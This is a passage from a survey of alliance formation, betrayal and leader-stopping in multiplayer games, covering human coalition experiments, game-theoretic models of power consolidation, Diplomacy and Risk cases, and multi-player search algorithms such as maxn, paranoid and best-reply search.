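| 1, 1, 1 | 33 | 17 | 30 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 13 | 12 | 64 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 24 | 40 | 15 | 11 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 9 | 20 | 59 | 2 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 60 |

With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players formed 59 of the 88 alliances, or 67%, which matches Chertkoff's fraction. But his calculation rules out an alliance between the two strongest players, and nine of these formed. The 90 games in each row came from only 30 trios, so they are weaker evidence than games from 90 separate groups would be. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the strongest player was certain to win whatever alliance formed, yet players still formed alliances in a third of the games. Shelly suggests that the students had come to value alliances for their own sake after playing so many games.

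Gamson's sharing rule was less accurate. In the games with weights of 4, 3 and 2, allies split the prize equally about 47% of the time, although the rule predicts a 60–40 split for the most common pair.

The two weaker players may have united partly because the strongest would otherwise have won. Chertkoff removed this threat in a 1966 experiment, modelled on a political convention, in which nobody could win without a partner. In his basic version, 14 of the 24 alliances were still between the two weaker players, while nine were between the strongest and weakest and one was between the two strongest.

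Harold Kelley and A. J. Arrowood argued in 1960 that the students were mistaking the weights for real power. Since any two players could beat the third, a weight of 4 gave no more bargaining power than a weight of 2. They had 30 trios play between 10 and 70 games each with weights of 4, 3 and 2, and each player kept the same weight throughout. The weaker pair was still favoured in the first three games, but by the last three, the differences between the pairs were no longer statistically significant. Vinacke and his colleagues replied in 1966 with an experiment in which they explained the true balance of power to some players. According to Shelly, this produced no general shift towards equal numbers, though the players who understood the explanation best did move that way.

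Shelly also ran an experiment that separates the choice of partner from the division of the prize. Forty trios communicated only through lights and switches. Half were required to split the prize equally, and half in proportion to their weights. If people choose weak partners because weak partners take a smaller share, the preference should disappear under equal splits. Shelly found no significant difference between the two rules, but with only 20 trios under each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Across both rules, the two weaker players united in 25 of 40 games with weights of 4, 3 and 2, and in 17 of 40 with weights of 3, 2 and 2.

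The preference for weak partners also depends on whether the alliance is certain to win. De Young found that people chose the weaker partner more often when any winning coalition was sure of the prize than when a stronger coalition only had a better chance of it. Chertkoff found that the strongest player became the most popular partner when that player had a better chance of later success. Preston argued that competitive people mistakenly favour the strongest partner in temporary alliances when they would gain more by joining the weak against the strong.

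Some groups of three agree to tie instead of forming an alliance against one player. Vinacke and Gullickson (1963), in *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions*, compared children, adolescents and students in the board race. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, six of ten trios of boys aged seven or eight agreed to a three-way tie at least once, as did four of ten trios of girls. No adolescent trios and hardly any student trios did. A three-way tie includes more players than a winning coalition needs, so the size principle fails for players who care about something other than winning.

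These tests support one prediction in a limited form, which is that the two weaker players unite more often than chance when they are new to the game and certain to win together. Caplow's and Gamson's explanations for this are less well supported, and the effect fades with experience in at least some groups.

### A bargaining cycle

Vinacke and Arkoff's rules made the first agreement final, so their experiment could not show what happens when the excluded player makes a better offer. When any two of three players can take the prize, the core is empty, so the excluded player can always make a better offer. The table starts with an equal split between Players 1 and 2 and lists the counter-offers until they return to the starting point, assuming that players accept any offer that improves their current share.

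| Offer | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Player 3 offers Player 2 a share of 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Player 1 offers Player 3 a share of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Player 2 offers Player 1 a share of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Player 3 offers Player 2 a share of 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 offers Player 3 a share of 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
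| Player 2 offers Player 1 a share of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

After six offers the players are back where they began. Each new agreement benefits both players who make it, but over the full cycle everyone averages only 1/3. Player 2, for example, gives up a secure 1/2 for 0.6 and has nothing after the next offer.

The cycle slows if players lose an amount *c* whenever they switch partners, but this loss alone stops it only when *c* is at least 0.5. An outsider must offer more than 0.5 + *c* to break up an equal split and, having nothing, would give away almost the whole prize to get back in. A smaller loss can still work if players look further ahead. A player who expects to average 1/3 after switching should turn down 0.6 and keep 0.5, as long as the current partner can be trusted to do the same.

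Repeated play can create this trust. Suppose two allies meet the same third player in a series of winner-take-all games, and each ally wins half of them. In any game, one ally can betray the other and win for certain, but afterwards nobody will form an alliance and everyone wins 1/3 of the time. If the chance of another game is always *d*, loyalty pays when

(1/2) / (1 − *d*) ≥ 1 + (*d*/3) / (1 − *d*)

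This requires *d* to be at least 3/4, so the players must expect an average of at least four games. If the other two instead unite against the traitor in every later game, a *d* of 1/2 is enough. This only works if the players can recognise a traitor when they meet again, so reputation does little to protect alliances between anonymous players who meet once.

A deadline stops a cycle of offers by leaving no time for another one. An outsider who can make the last offer only needs to give one ally slightly more than 0.5 and keeps the rest. In Diplomacy, a player who discovers a betrayal when everyone reveals their orders cannot make a counter-offer until the next turn.

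### When allies should part

An alliance in a game with one winner has a last round even if the rules set no time limit. Once two allies have eliminated everyone else, no further agreement can benefit both. Both can foresee this, so each has to consider whether it will be the stronger of the two when the last other player is eliminated.

Suppose three players, A, B and C, each have a 1/3 chance of winning if nobody forms an alliance, and A and B are sure to eliminate C if they work together. If A then has a chance *p* of beating B, the alliance benefits both only when *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3, because each needs a better than 1/3 chance of winning the final contest. If A would win that contest 80% of the time, B's chance with the alliance is 20%, and B does better by leaving while C is still strong enough to affect the outcome. A may be able to keep B's support by letting B take more of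 the gains along the way.

An agent does best to betray an ally when breaking away now gives it a better chance of winning than waiting. This depends on how much work is still needed against the third player and on whether the ally can retaliate. A fixed final turn makes alliances less stable, because betrayal on that turn has no later consequences and a promise to cooperate then is not credible. If both allies expect betrayal on the last turn, they have less reason to cooperate on the turn before, and the same reasoning can carry back to the start. This argument is weaker when the agents don't know which turn will be the last, because allies may still need each other on the next turn.

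### An endgame in So Long Sucker

De Carufel and Jerade proved that once only two players and their two colours remain in So Long Sucker, one player can always force a win. If no pile has more than one chip, the player to move wins only if they hold more chips of their own colour than the opponent holds of theirs, so the opponent wins if the counts are equal.

Players' own-colour chips decide the result because players need them to pass the turn back before running out of chips. If Blue plays a blue chip on an empty pile, the turn passes to Red, but if Blue plays a captured red chip there, Blue has to move again.

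This result can show when it is safe to drop an ally. Suppose Blue and Red have been working together against Green, who has run out of chips. Yellow is out, no green or yellow chips remain, no pile has more than one chip, and neither ally holds any captured chips. On its turn, Blue can put a blue chip on an empty pile and give Green the turn. Green cannot play, and Red has no captured chip to give it, so Green is out and the turn returns to Blue.

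If Blue had four blue chips to Red's three before this move, they now have three each, and Blue loses because it has to move first. If Blue had five, the count is now four to three and Blue wins. Blue therefore needs a lead of at least two chips before eliminating Green. A lead of one is enough if Blue holds a captured red chip, because Blue can play that instead and keep all the blue ones. But if Red holds a captured chip, Red can give it to Green and keep the three-player game going. The safest ally to betray is therefore one who has fewer chips of their own colour and no captured chips to give the third player.

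Taller piles change the count because players can capture them. Let *b* and *r* be the blue and red chips that Blue and Red hold in their own colours. Among piles of two or more chips, let *B* be the number of blue chips in those with blue on top, and *R* the number of red chips in those with red on top. Let *M* be the largest number of red chips in any one of these red-topped piles. If Blue is to move and both players hold at least one chip of their own colour, Blue wins exactly when

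*b* + *B* > *r* + *R* − *M*

Blue can capture all the blue-topped piles immediately, then cover the largest red-topped pile before Red can take it, which is why *M* is subtracted. Suppose Blue holds three blue chips, Red holds four red chips, and a blue-topped pile contains two blue chips. Blue wins five to four. If there are also two red-topped piles, one with two red chips and one with one, Red's total becomes 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, and Red wins the tie. Regardless of what is on the table, Blue loses if it has no blue chips in hand, and it wins if it has at least one and Red has none.

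Since the final contest is already decided, only one of the two allies benefits from eliminating the third player. The other should try to keep that player in the game. The allies may be unable to tell who is ahead, because the chips of eliminated players often remain in play. De Carufel and Jerade do not solve the endgames with extra colours or any positions with three players.

### Evidence from artificial agents

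The experiments testing which two of three players unite all used human subjects, mostly students, and the early ones offered no reward beyond points. Some of their results may reflect human habits, such as treating a larger number as a sign of greater power or avoiding an awkward refusal. A program that calculates coalition values would have no reason to favour the weaker partner in a game where every pair is equally strong, but an agent trained on human writing might do so anyway. Sharan (2024) noted in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* that researchers working on game-playing programs had paid the game little attention, so it offers little evidence from the field's early years.

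Language models have formed coalitions in experiments, but under different conditions. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes with GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, all now old models. Agents with different skills sorted themselves into teams, and each team's value was based on its members' best skills, with a deduction for the effort of coordinating them. With ordinary prompts, 41.8% of the arrangements were stable, meaning that no agent would have preferred another team. Prompting the agents to compare teams step by step raised this to 73.2%.

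Small teams can do better in this setting too. In one worked example, a pair has a value of 0.21 and all three agents together have a value of 0.07. But the third agent lowers the total because coordinating with it uses up more value than it adds, whereas in Riker's theory an extra member takes a share of a fixed prize. One team's success also doesn't hurt the other teams, so the agents had no leader to unite against and no final contest with their own partners. The experiment therefore does not test whether language models follow Caplow's or Gamson's predictions, or when they would betray an ally to win.

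## Stopping a player who is about to win

The leader is the player currently most likely to win. If nobody stops the leader, everyone else will probably get nothing. Even if the others all want to prevent this, they must also notice the lead, have enough combined strength, act in time, and prefer the result of stopping the leader to what they would get by standing aside or helping the leader.

### Four conditions

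The player with the highest score is not always the most likely to win. Everyone in Diplomacy can count supply centres, but a power with 12 centres and no enemy free to attack it may be more likely to win than a power with 14 that is fighting on two fronts. Players who judge by the count alone may therefore unite against the wrong power.

The other players' strength helps them stop a leader only if they can combine it. In Diplomacy, for example, if three players each attack a different province of the leader's with one army, and one army defends each province, all three attacks fail. If two of the armies instead support the third in attacking one province, the attackers outnumber the defender three to one and the attack succeeds.

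The other players often have to start before the danger is obvious. Suppose the leader gains two centres at every count, and the others need two counts to move their units into position. If the leader has 13 centres when they start, it will have 17 when they are ready, one short of victory. If it has 14 when they start, it will win just as they get into position.

Even players who could stop the leader in time may decline to, because removing one dangerous rival can leave them facing another.

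### Self-enforcing coalitions

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this last condition in 2008 as a struggle inside a ruling group. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) summarises the model and builds on it. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and any coalition with more than half of the remaining members' power can remove everyone else. The survivors share the benefits of ruling, which Polborn and Polborn divide in proportion to power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so before joining an attack each member has to work out whether its partners will attack it next.

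Solving the model starts with the smallest groups. Two players of unequal power cannot share for long, because the stronger removes the weaker. Three players can share if none holds more than half of their combined power. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part.

Now suppose four players have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11. The three weaker players have 12 between them, so they can remove the strongest. Afterwards none of them holds more than half of the remaining 12, so they are safe from one another. Their shares of the total power rise from 14%, 18% and 23% to 25%, 33% and 42%. This coalition is self-enforcing, meaning it holds together without a binding agreement, because no part of it can safely turn on the rest.

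The player with 10 could also reach a majority with any one partner, but nobody joins because that player would then remove the partner. Joining as a pair would be no safer, since even the players with 4 and 5 have only 9 between them.

A leader can survive if the second-strongest player is also dangerous to the weaker ones. In an example from Polborn and Polborn, four players have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker players hold 21 of the 41 units of power, which is enough to remove the leader. But the player with 11 would then hold more than half of the remaining 21 and could remove the other two, so those two refuse to help and the leader stays.

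In a contest with one winner, the players with 3, 4 and 5 cannot share the win after the player with 10 is gone. Two of them will remove the third, and the stronger of those two will win. The 5 wins with either partner, the 4 wins only if it joins the 3 against the 5, and the 3 always loses. But the 4 and the 5 have only 9 between them, so they need the 3's help to remove the 10. The 3 gains nothing by helping them, and it would gain nothing by joining the 10 either.

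### When chance decides the fights

The weakest player has more reason to take part if the stronger side can lose. In Polborn and Polborn's model, an attacking side with total power *a* beats a defending side with total power *d* with probability

*a*^α / (*a*^α + *d*^α)

The number α measures how strongly power determines the result. When α is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as in the 2008 model. When α is greater than 1, players fight better together than apart, and the stronger of any two survivors always gains by attacking the other. Any fight among three players therefore eventually leads to a single winner.

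If nobody fights, the players share the benefits in proportion to their power. The model can also describe a winner-take-all game if we treat these shares as the players' chances of winning when nobody forms an alliance. The table shows each player's chances for powers of 3, 4 and 5, with α = 4.

| | Player with 3 | Player with 4 | Player with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fight | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| The 3 and the 4 fight the 5 together | 19% | 60% | 21% |
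| The 4 fights the 5 while the 3 stays out | 15% | 22% | 63% |

The weakest player would turn down a proposal to attack the strongest, because its chance of winning would fall from 25% to 19%. But the middle player can attack without the weakest player's agreement. Once it does, peace is no longer an option, and the weakest player has a 19% chance if it joins the attack and 15% if it stays out, so it joins. A player who can foresee this should regard the middle player as the leader, although it is not the strongest.

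Polborn and Polborn take their historical example from the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, whom many saw as Lenin's heir. He then removed Kamenev and Zinoviev with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, and later turned on those three.

The same players may act differently if luck matters more. With α = 2, the weakest player still refuses to attack the strongest, because its chance of winning would be 24%. The middle player then raises its chance slightly, from 33% to 35%, by helping the strongest remove the weakest, and the strongest player's chance rises to 55%. But players of nearly equal power have good reason to unite, even though they know they will fight each other later. With powers of 32, 33 and 35 and α = 4, the two weaker players have chances of 43% and 49% if they attack the strongest together.

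The formula also shows how much harder a leader becomes to stop if the others wait while it grows. With α = 4, a leader's chance of beating everyone else combined is 31% if it holds 45% of all power, 50% if it holds half, and 69% if it holds 55%. Polborn and Polborn prove that a player with more than half of the power does better by attacking the other two than by waiting. Their model cannot show when the others should attack a growing leader, because it keeps every player's power fixed until someone removes that player.

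They find that peace among three players is rare. It occurs only for intermediate values of α, and mostly when the two weaker players together are barely stronger than the strongest. Above α = 20, almost no distribution of power is stable.

### The balance of power

Political scientists had already asked whether rival states would stop one state from dominating the others. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that national leaders want resources but also want their countries to survive, and that they consider what future conflicts their actions will create. The theory distinguishes two kinds of stability. In a book that develops it, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call a system stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter and requires that the distribution of wealth and power change only because some economies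 grow faster than others.

Niou and Ordeshook (1990) concluded in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* that self-interest alone can produce stability in at least one abstract world, without anyone to enforce agreements. According to Polborn and Polborn, stability in that model requires one player to hold exactly half of the resources. The remaining players together hold as much as that player, so neither side can defeat the other. Nobody will help that player, because any gain would give it a majority and let it take everything.

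Players in this kind of model can take part of a rival's resources without eliminating it, so a threatened player may be able to prevent an attack by giving up some of its own. Suppose three players hold 40, 35 and 25, and the first and third plan to attack the second. The second could give 10 to the first, leaving holdings of 50, 25 and 25. The first player then has the most that the others can safely let it have, so it no longer gains from attacking. The 2008 model and Polborn and Polborn's model don't allow such transfers, and in both, the loser of a fight is out of the game.

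This kind of balance stops anyone from winning, so it suits games that can end in a draw. It is fragile when resources grow, because a player with exactly half of them needs only a small gain to dominate. Ordeshook and colleagues therefore extended the theory to include economic growth and preventive war.

### Who does the work?

Even when every opponent wants to stop the leader, each would prefer that someone else do it. When one player acting alone can stop the leader, game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that if the leader is stopped, an opponent who stayed out has a 30% chance of winning and one who spent resources to stop the leader has a 21% chance, and that the leader wins if nobody acts. The benefit *b* of stopping the leader is then 0.30, the cost *c* of acting is 0.09, and *c*/*b* is 0.3.

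Let *q* be the probability that each of *n* opponents stays out. A player who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player who stays out gets *b* unless all *n* − 1 others stay out too, so its expected payoff is *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹). In an equilibrium where everyone randomises in the same way, the two payoffs must be equal:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), so *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*

The probability that nobody acts is *q*ⁿ, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). With a ratio of 0.3, the results are:

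| Potential stoppers | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

When more players could stop the leader, it is more likely that nobody does, because each relies more on the others. As their number grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 0.3.

The players can avoid this if they agree on who will act, though each would prefer it to be someone else. Turn order can also decide who acts. If players move one after another and can see what the others have done, the last one able to stop the leader has to make the sacrifice, and the earlier players can leave it to that player. This fails if the last player has no chance of winning and so no reason to act.

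Suppose instead that at least two of three players must act at the same time to stop the leader, with the same loss from acting and the same gain from success as before. One player's action matters only if exactly one of the other two acts. If each acts with probability *p*, this happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Acting is worthwhile when this probability is above 0.3, so *p* must be between about 0.18 and 0.82.

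There are now several equilibria. In one, each player acts 82% of the time, and the block succeeds in 91% of cases. In another, nobody acts, because each player expects the others not to act and acting alone only wastes resources. A player who believes that each of the others has less than an 18% chance of acting should stay out, however much it wants to stop the leader. When all three must act, each needs to believe there is at least a 30% chance that the other two will both act. If those two decide independently and are equally likely to act, each must act at least 55% of the time.

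Rivalry between allies may reduce free-riding. In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler model enemies who unite against a common threat without trusting each other. In their model, this distrust leads both allies to commit more resources to the fight, which makes success more likely. The weaker ally commits a larger proportion of its resources than the stronger one, the opposite of what Mancur Olson's theory of collective action predicts.

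### Kingmakers

A kingmaker is a player who can no longer win but can decide who does. In a simple example, three gladiators have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The gladiator whose turn it is must attack one of the others. The weaker fighter dies, and the stronger fighter's strength falls by the weaker fighter's strength. The survivor then fights the gladiator who stayed out.

| First fight | Survivor's remaining strength | Winner of the contest |
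|---|---|---|
| 3 against 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 against 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 against 5 | 1 | 3 |

Whoever stays out of the first fight wins. The gladiator who moves first must fight, so it is a kingmaker that cannot win but chooses who does. If the 4 moves first, it can stop the 5 by attacking it, but then the 3 wins. If it attacks the 3 instead, the 5 wins.

A reward for second place would lead the 4 to attack the 3 instead of the 5, the strongest gladiator. The 4 would die first if it attacked the 5, but it can finish second by attacking the 3. Designers sometimes reward lower places to give losing players something to play for, but here the reward would protect the leader.

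If the rules allow a draw, a kingmaker can push for one instead of choosing a winner. Suppose two players could each still win, and a third can only choose between them. The third player can demand a draw and threaten that if either contender refuses, it will help the other win. The threat is credible because the kingmaker loses nothing by carrying it out, and both contenders have reason to agree because they prefer a draw to a certain loss.

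When a game has no draws and no reward for second place, analysts cannot predict from the payoffs what a kingmaker will do. A human player may repay a favour or take revenge. A program that maximises only its own chance of winning has no reason to prefer one winner over another, so its choice may depend on how its code breaks ties. Analysts can therefore mistake an arbitrary choice for loyalty or collusion.

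### The leader's counter-moves

A leader who expects opposition can try to hide the lead. In the board game Puerto Rico, for example, players conceal their victory points, so opponents have to keep count from memory. When the score is public, a leader can still keep its plans secret or persuade the others that someone else is the greater danger. Opponents can best respond by estimating each player's chance of winning from its position and possible moves, and by checking any warning from a player who would benefit from it.

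The leader may need to persuade only one opponent to stay out if the block needs every member to win. In the game with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the leader is safe if any one of the other three stays out. If the survivors can share the benefits, the weakest player has good reason to refuse an offer, because the leader could remove it afterwards. If only one player can win, the weakest has nothing to lose by accepting, so a small favour might be enough, such as a promise of help in a later game.

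The others can protect themselves by recruiting more allies than they need. If five players oppose the leader and any three can stop it, the leader has to buy off three of them. But spare allies make free-riding more tempting, so the members still need to agree on who will do what.

A leader can also avoid alarming the others until it is able to win all at once. A Diplomacy power with 15 of the 18 centres it needs is about to win if it can reach three poorly defended centres before the next count. Opponents should therefore add the most a player could capture before the next count to what it already has, and give priority to defending the centres that would complete a victory.

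### Blocking lines in Diplomacy

The clearest example of an effective block is the stalemate line in Diplomacy, a set of positions that the defenders can hold forever against any attack. A player needs 18 of the 34 centres to win, so the line must keep at least 17 from the leader. A leader stuck at 17 has exactly half of the centres, as in Niou and Ordeshook's stable balance.

The line works because geography limits how many units can attack one province. Suppose the leader can reach a province from only three neighbouring ones. The leader can then attack with one unit and support it with two more, for a strength of three. A defending unit with two supporters also has a strength of three, and the attack fails because ties favour the defender. The supporters must stand where the leader cannot attack them, since an attack could cut their support. The three defending units can belong to three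 different players, but if one supporter leaves, the defence falls to two and the leader breaks through.

Whether the allies will hold the line depends on how the game can end. If three players hold the leader to a four-way draw, each of the four gets a quarter of the prize. A player who leaves the line lets the leader win and gets nothing, unless it can win instead. But if the game has a time limit, as the 2023 rules allow, a leader with 17 centres will usually win without crossing the line, so the others have to take centres back.

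### Short alliances in Risk

In Risk, players conquer territories by rolling dice, and the last one left wins. In *Impact of Collusion and Coalitions in RISK*, Knudsen analysed 75 online four-player games, looking for pairs of players who did little damage to each other compared with the damage they did to the others. Knudsen calls this collusion, although Risk's rules allow it. Knudsen found 767 periods of apparent cooperation, of which about 36% lasted one round and 32% lasted two. The paper concludes that 70% lasted less than two rounds, but according to its own counts, that is roughly the share that lasted less than three.

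Some of the short alliances were probably coincidences. If two players in a four-player game each attack one opponent at random, they will both attack the same third player 2/9 of the time. The chance of this happening two rounds in a row is only 4/81, or about 5%.

Knudsen ranked the players by their armies, territories and expected reinforcements, and added up the changes in the two allies' ranks. The total did not change in 53% of the periods, rose in 30% and fell in 17%. Pairs that held more than 60% of all power tended to gain, while those with less than 40% tended to lose. This fits the condition that a block needs enough joint strength, but strong players may have gained for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

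The weaker ally ended the alliance first in 60% of cases. Knudsen suggests that the stronger ally may have trusted its partner for longer. The weaker ally may also have had more to fear from the fight that would follow. The study counted every cooperating pair, including those with the leader, so it does not measure how often players tried to stop a leader or how often they succeeded.

### Learning to stop attackers in the Junior High Game

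Computer scientists have tested learning agents against hostile coalitions in the Junior High Game, where ten players compete for popularity, which represents both wealth and power. Each starts with a popularity of 100. In every round, players choose how many tokens to keep for defence, give to others and use to attack. Tokens from popular players have more effect. Players who give to one another can all become more popular, so the game is not zero-sum.

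Kretchmer and Crandall, in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, put eight learning agents in games with two scripted attackers. The attackers recognise each other by keeping all their tokens in the first round, and from then on they attack the weakest remaining victim together. Eight agents tuned to imitate human play held only about half of these attackers to a final popularity below 5, the threshold for a successful defence.

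The researchers then tried three ways of helping the agents. They let some agents exchange simple messages, such as accusations and announcements of whom they would attack. They gave some a "fear" mechanism, which rated other groups by their aggression, size and growth, and by how much other agents feared them. They also varied the training partners, with agents evolving over 200 generations alongside randomly chosen agents, copies of themselves, or a mixture of the two. The table shows the average final popularity of each type in games with the two attackers.

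| Training partners | No chat or fear | Chat only | Fear only | Chat and fear | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 81 | 85 | 73 | 96 | 95.6–99.5% |
| Half copies, half random | 136 | 153 | 135 | 160 | 94.9–98.1% |
| Copies only | 149 | 181 | 147 | 176 | 93.4–98.1% |

All twelve types stopped nearly all the attackers, but they kept very different shares of their tokens for defence. Agents that had trained with random partners kept about three quarters or more and ended up less popular than they started. Those that had trained with copies of themselves gave away more than half and became more popular despite the attacks. Chat also raised final popularity by a statistically significant amount, as we would expect if the agents needed to know that others would act with them.

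Fear alone made no significant difference. An agent may correctly identify a threat and want to attack it, but this achieves little unless enough others attack at the same time. Researchers who record hostility toward a leader, whether in messages, attacks or language models' changing attitudes to a growing power, therefore need separate evidence that the hostility stopped the leader. They can test this by replaying the same position many times, with and without the opponents' joint action, and comparing how often the leader wins.

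The two scripted attackers start no stronger than anyone else, so beating them is easier than stopping an established leader. Kretchmer and Crandall came closer to testing the harder problem when they mixed five of their trained agents with five of the human-like ones. In some games, several human-like agents grew powerful and then eliminated the others. Without chat, the trained agents often failed to stop them, although the researchers had designed the fear mechanism partly to prevent such growth. The attackers in training were openly hostile from the second round, so the trained agents had never practised against players that cooperated first and turned on them later.

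## Planning moves when the other players may unite

A program that plays a board game usually chooses its move by looking ahead at its possible moves, the replies to each, and the replies to those, which together form a game tree. The end of the game is normally too far away, so the program stops after some number of moves and estimates each player's prospects with an evaluation function, which may be a formula or a trained neural network. It then works back through the tree to find its best move. In a zero-sum game with one opponent, it can assume that the opponent will pick the move that is worst for the program. With several opponents, it has to guess whether each one will pursue its own score, attack the program or attack someone else.

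### A tree with two answers

Suppose player A moves Left or Right, and player B then chooses how the game ends. Player C has no move but still receives a payoff. The table lists the payoffs to A, B and C in that order.

| A's move | B's first option | B's second option |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 6, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 7 |
| Right | 4, 4, 2 | 3, 1, 6 |

*An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games* (Luckhardt and Irani, 1986) proposed a rule called maxⁿ, which assumes that every player chooses the outcome with the highest payoff for itself. If A plays Left, B chooses a payoff of 3 over 2, and A gets 6. If A plays Right, B chooses 4 over 1, and A gets 4. A program using maxⁿ to play as A therefore chooses Left, with a predicted payoff of 6.

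*On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant and Korf, 2000) describes paranoid search, which treats all the opponents as one hostile player. Under that assumption, B would hold A to 1 after Left and to 3 after Right, so the program plays Right to secure 3.

If A makes either assumption and it is wrong, A gets 2 points less than it could have. It gets 1 instead of 3 if it plays Left and B sides with C, and 4 instead of 6 if it plays Right and B plays for itself. If B sides with C with probability *p*, Left gives A an average of 6 − 5*p* points and Right gives 4 − *p*, so Left is better when *p* is below 1/2.

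But B may be more willing to side with C after Left than after Right. After Left, B gives up only 1 point to raise C's payoff by 6, and C might find a way to make up for B's loss. After Right, B would have to give up 3 points to raise C's payoff by 4. If B would never give up that much, Right is worth 4, and A should play Left only if *p* is below 0.4. Neither maxⁿ nor paranoid search accounts for how much a player would give up by joining a pact.

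Luckhardt and Irani proved that maxⁿ finds a Nash equilibrium if the program can search the whole tree. The equilibrium does not guarantee A its 6 points, because B can still hurt A by accepting a small loss. They also showed how to plan against a known coalition by treating its members as one player who receives their combined payoff. In a four-player game, a program could use this method to plan against two allies and an independent third opponent. The method only works if the allies are correctly identified and the alliance lasts.

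### When a player has nothing to choose between

Maxⁿ also has trouble with ties. In an example from Schadd and Winands's *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games*, one of Player 1's two moves gives it 6 points. After the other move, Player 2 gets 2 points whatever it does, but its choice gives Player 1 either 7 or 5. Player 1's best move therefore depends on how the program expects Player 2 to break the tie, although Luckhardt and Irani thought the program could assume either option, since each leads to an equilibrium.

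Ties are common in winner-take-all games. A kingmaker, a player who cannot win but can decide who does, scores the same whichever opponent wins, so maxⁿ cannot predict its choice. Schadd and Winands made their maxⁿ program more cautious by having it assume that opponents break ties against it.

### What the paranoid assumption buys

Paranoid search can save a great deal of time. Suppose a program has found that Right is worth 3 and is now examining Left. If it first finds that B can hold A to 1, it can reject Left without examining B's other option, since a hostile B would never choose anything better for A. This is called alpha-beta pruning. A program using maxⁿ has to examine the other option because B might prefer it, as B does here.

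In Sergeant Major, a three-player card game, Sturtevant and Korf found that search under the paranoid assumption examined a third as many positions as their best pruning method for ordinary multi-player trees. Adding bounds on the possible scores cut that number by another factor of 12.

This speed may explain much of paranoid search's success. Schadd and Winands suggest that paranoid search can beat maxⁿ in Chinese Checkers because it looks further ahead. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2021) cites a study that built both the paranoid and maxⁿ assumptions into Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations and does not use alpha-beta pruning. In that study, maxⁿ did better in three-player Chinese Checkers.

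According to *An Overview of Search Techniques*, paranoid programs often play too defensively because their opponents are not actually cooperating. Searching further ahead can make this worse. A paranoid program that searched to the end of the game would find its coalition value, the payoff it can guarantee alone, and in many games this is close to nothing whatever it does. In three-player Rolit, a version of Othello, on a 6×6 board, the first two players cannot guarantee any points against united opponents, and the third can guarantee one only because it places the last piece. If every move looks lost, the search gives no basis for choosing one that would win against ordinary opponents.

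### Best-reply search

Schadd and Winands proposed best-reply search, a compromise in which only one opponent moves between the program's turns. It considers every opponent's moves, picks the move that hurts the program most, and has the other opponents pass. Suppose each of two opponents could capture one of the program's pieces but would gain nothing by it. Paranoid search predicts the loss of two pieces, best-reply search predicts the loss of one, and maxⁿ gives no reason to predict any.

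Skipping turns makes the tree much smaller. The table applies Schadd and Winands' formulas to a game with four players and ten possible moves per turn, when the program looks two full rounds ahead.

| Method | Approximate number of positions |
|---|---|
| Maxⁿ without pruning | 100,000,000 |
| Paranoid search, best case | 1,000,000 |
| Best-reply search, best case | 1,000 |

In Schadd and Winands' tests, best-reply search beat maxⁿ in Chinese Checkers, Rolit and Focus, a game of capturing stacked pieces. It also beat paranoid search in Chinese Checkers and Focus, and matched it in Rolit. But it can miss an attack that needs two opponents to move in the same round. Because it skips turns, it can also create positions that the rules forbid. In Hearts, for example, players would end up with different numbers of cards.

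*Improving Best-Reply Search*, by Esser, Gras and colleagues, introduced BRS+, which avoids the illegal positions. Instead of passing, the other opponents make the legal move that a quick ranking puts first. In four-player chess, BRS+ won 8.3% more games than the original against maxⁿ and 11.1% more against paranoid search.

Esser and colleagues' tests of the older methods show that the best choice can depend on the opponents. Best-reply search won 58.9% of its games against paranoid search when only these two types played. But when maxⁿ programs joined them in a series of 1,440 games, paranoid search won 42.1%, best-reply search 38.4% and maxⁿ 19.6%. The researchers suggest that paranoid search was slightly better than best-reply search at exploiting maxⁿ.

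### Changing the assumption during a game

A program can change its assumption about the other players during a game. Lorenz and Tscheuschner's coalition-mixer, written for four-player chess, considers possible coalitions against the strongest player and combines the resulting moves. Schadd and Winands warn that this may lead to weak play when no such coalition exists.

Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus (2009), in *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games*, designed a simpler method called MP-Mix for games with one winner. Before each move, the program estimates every player's score and subtracts the second-highest from the highest. It then follows one of three rules:

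- If the program leads by at least a set margin *T*d, it uses paranoid search.
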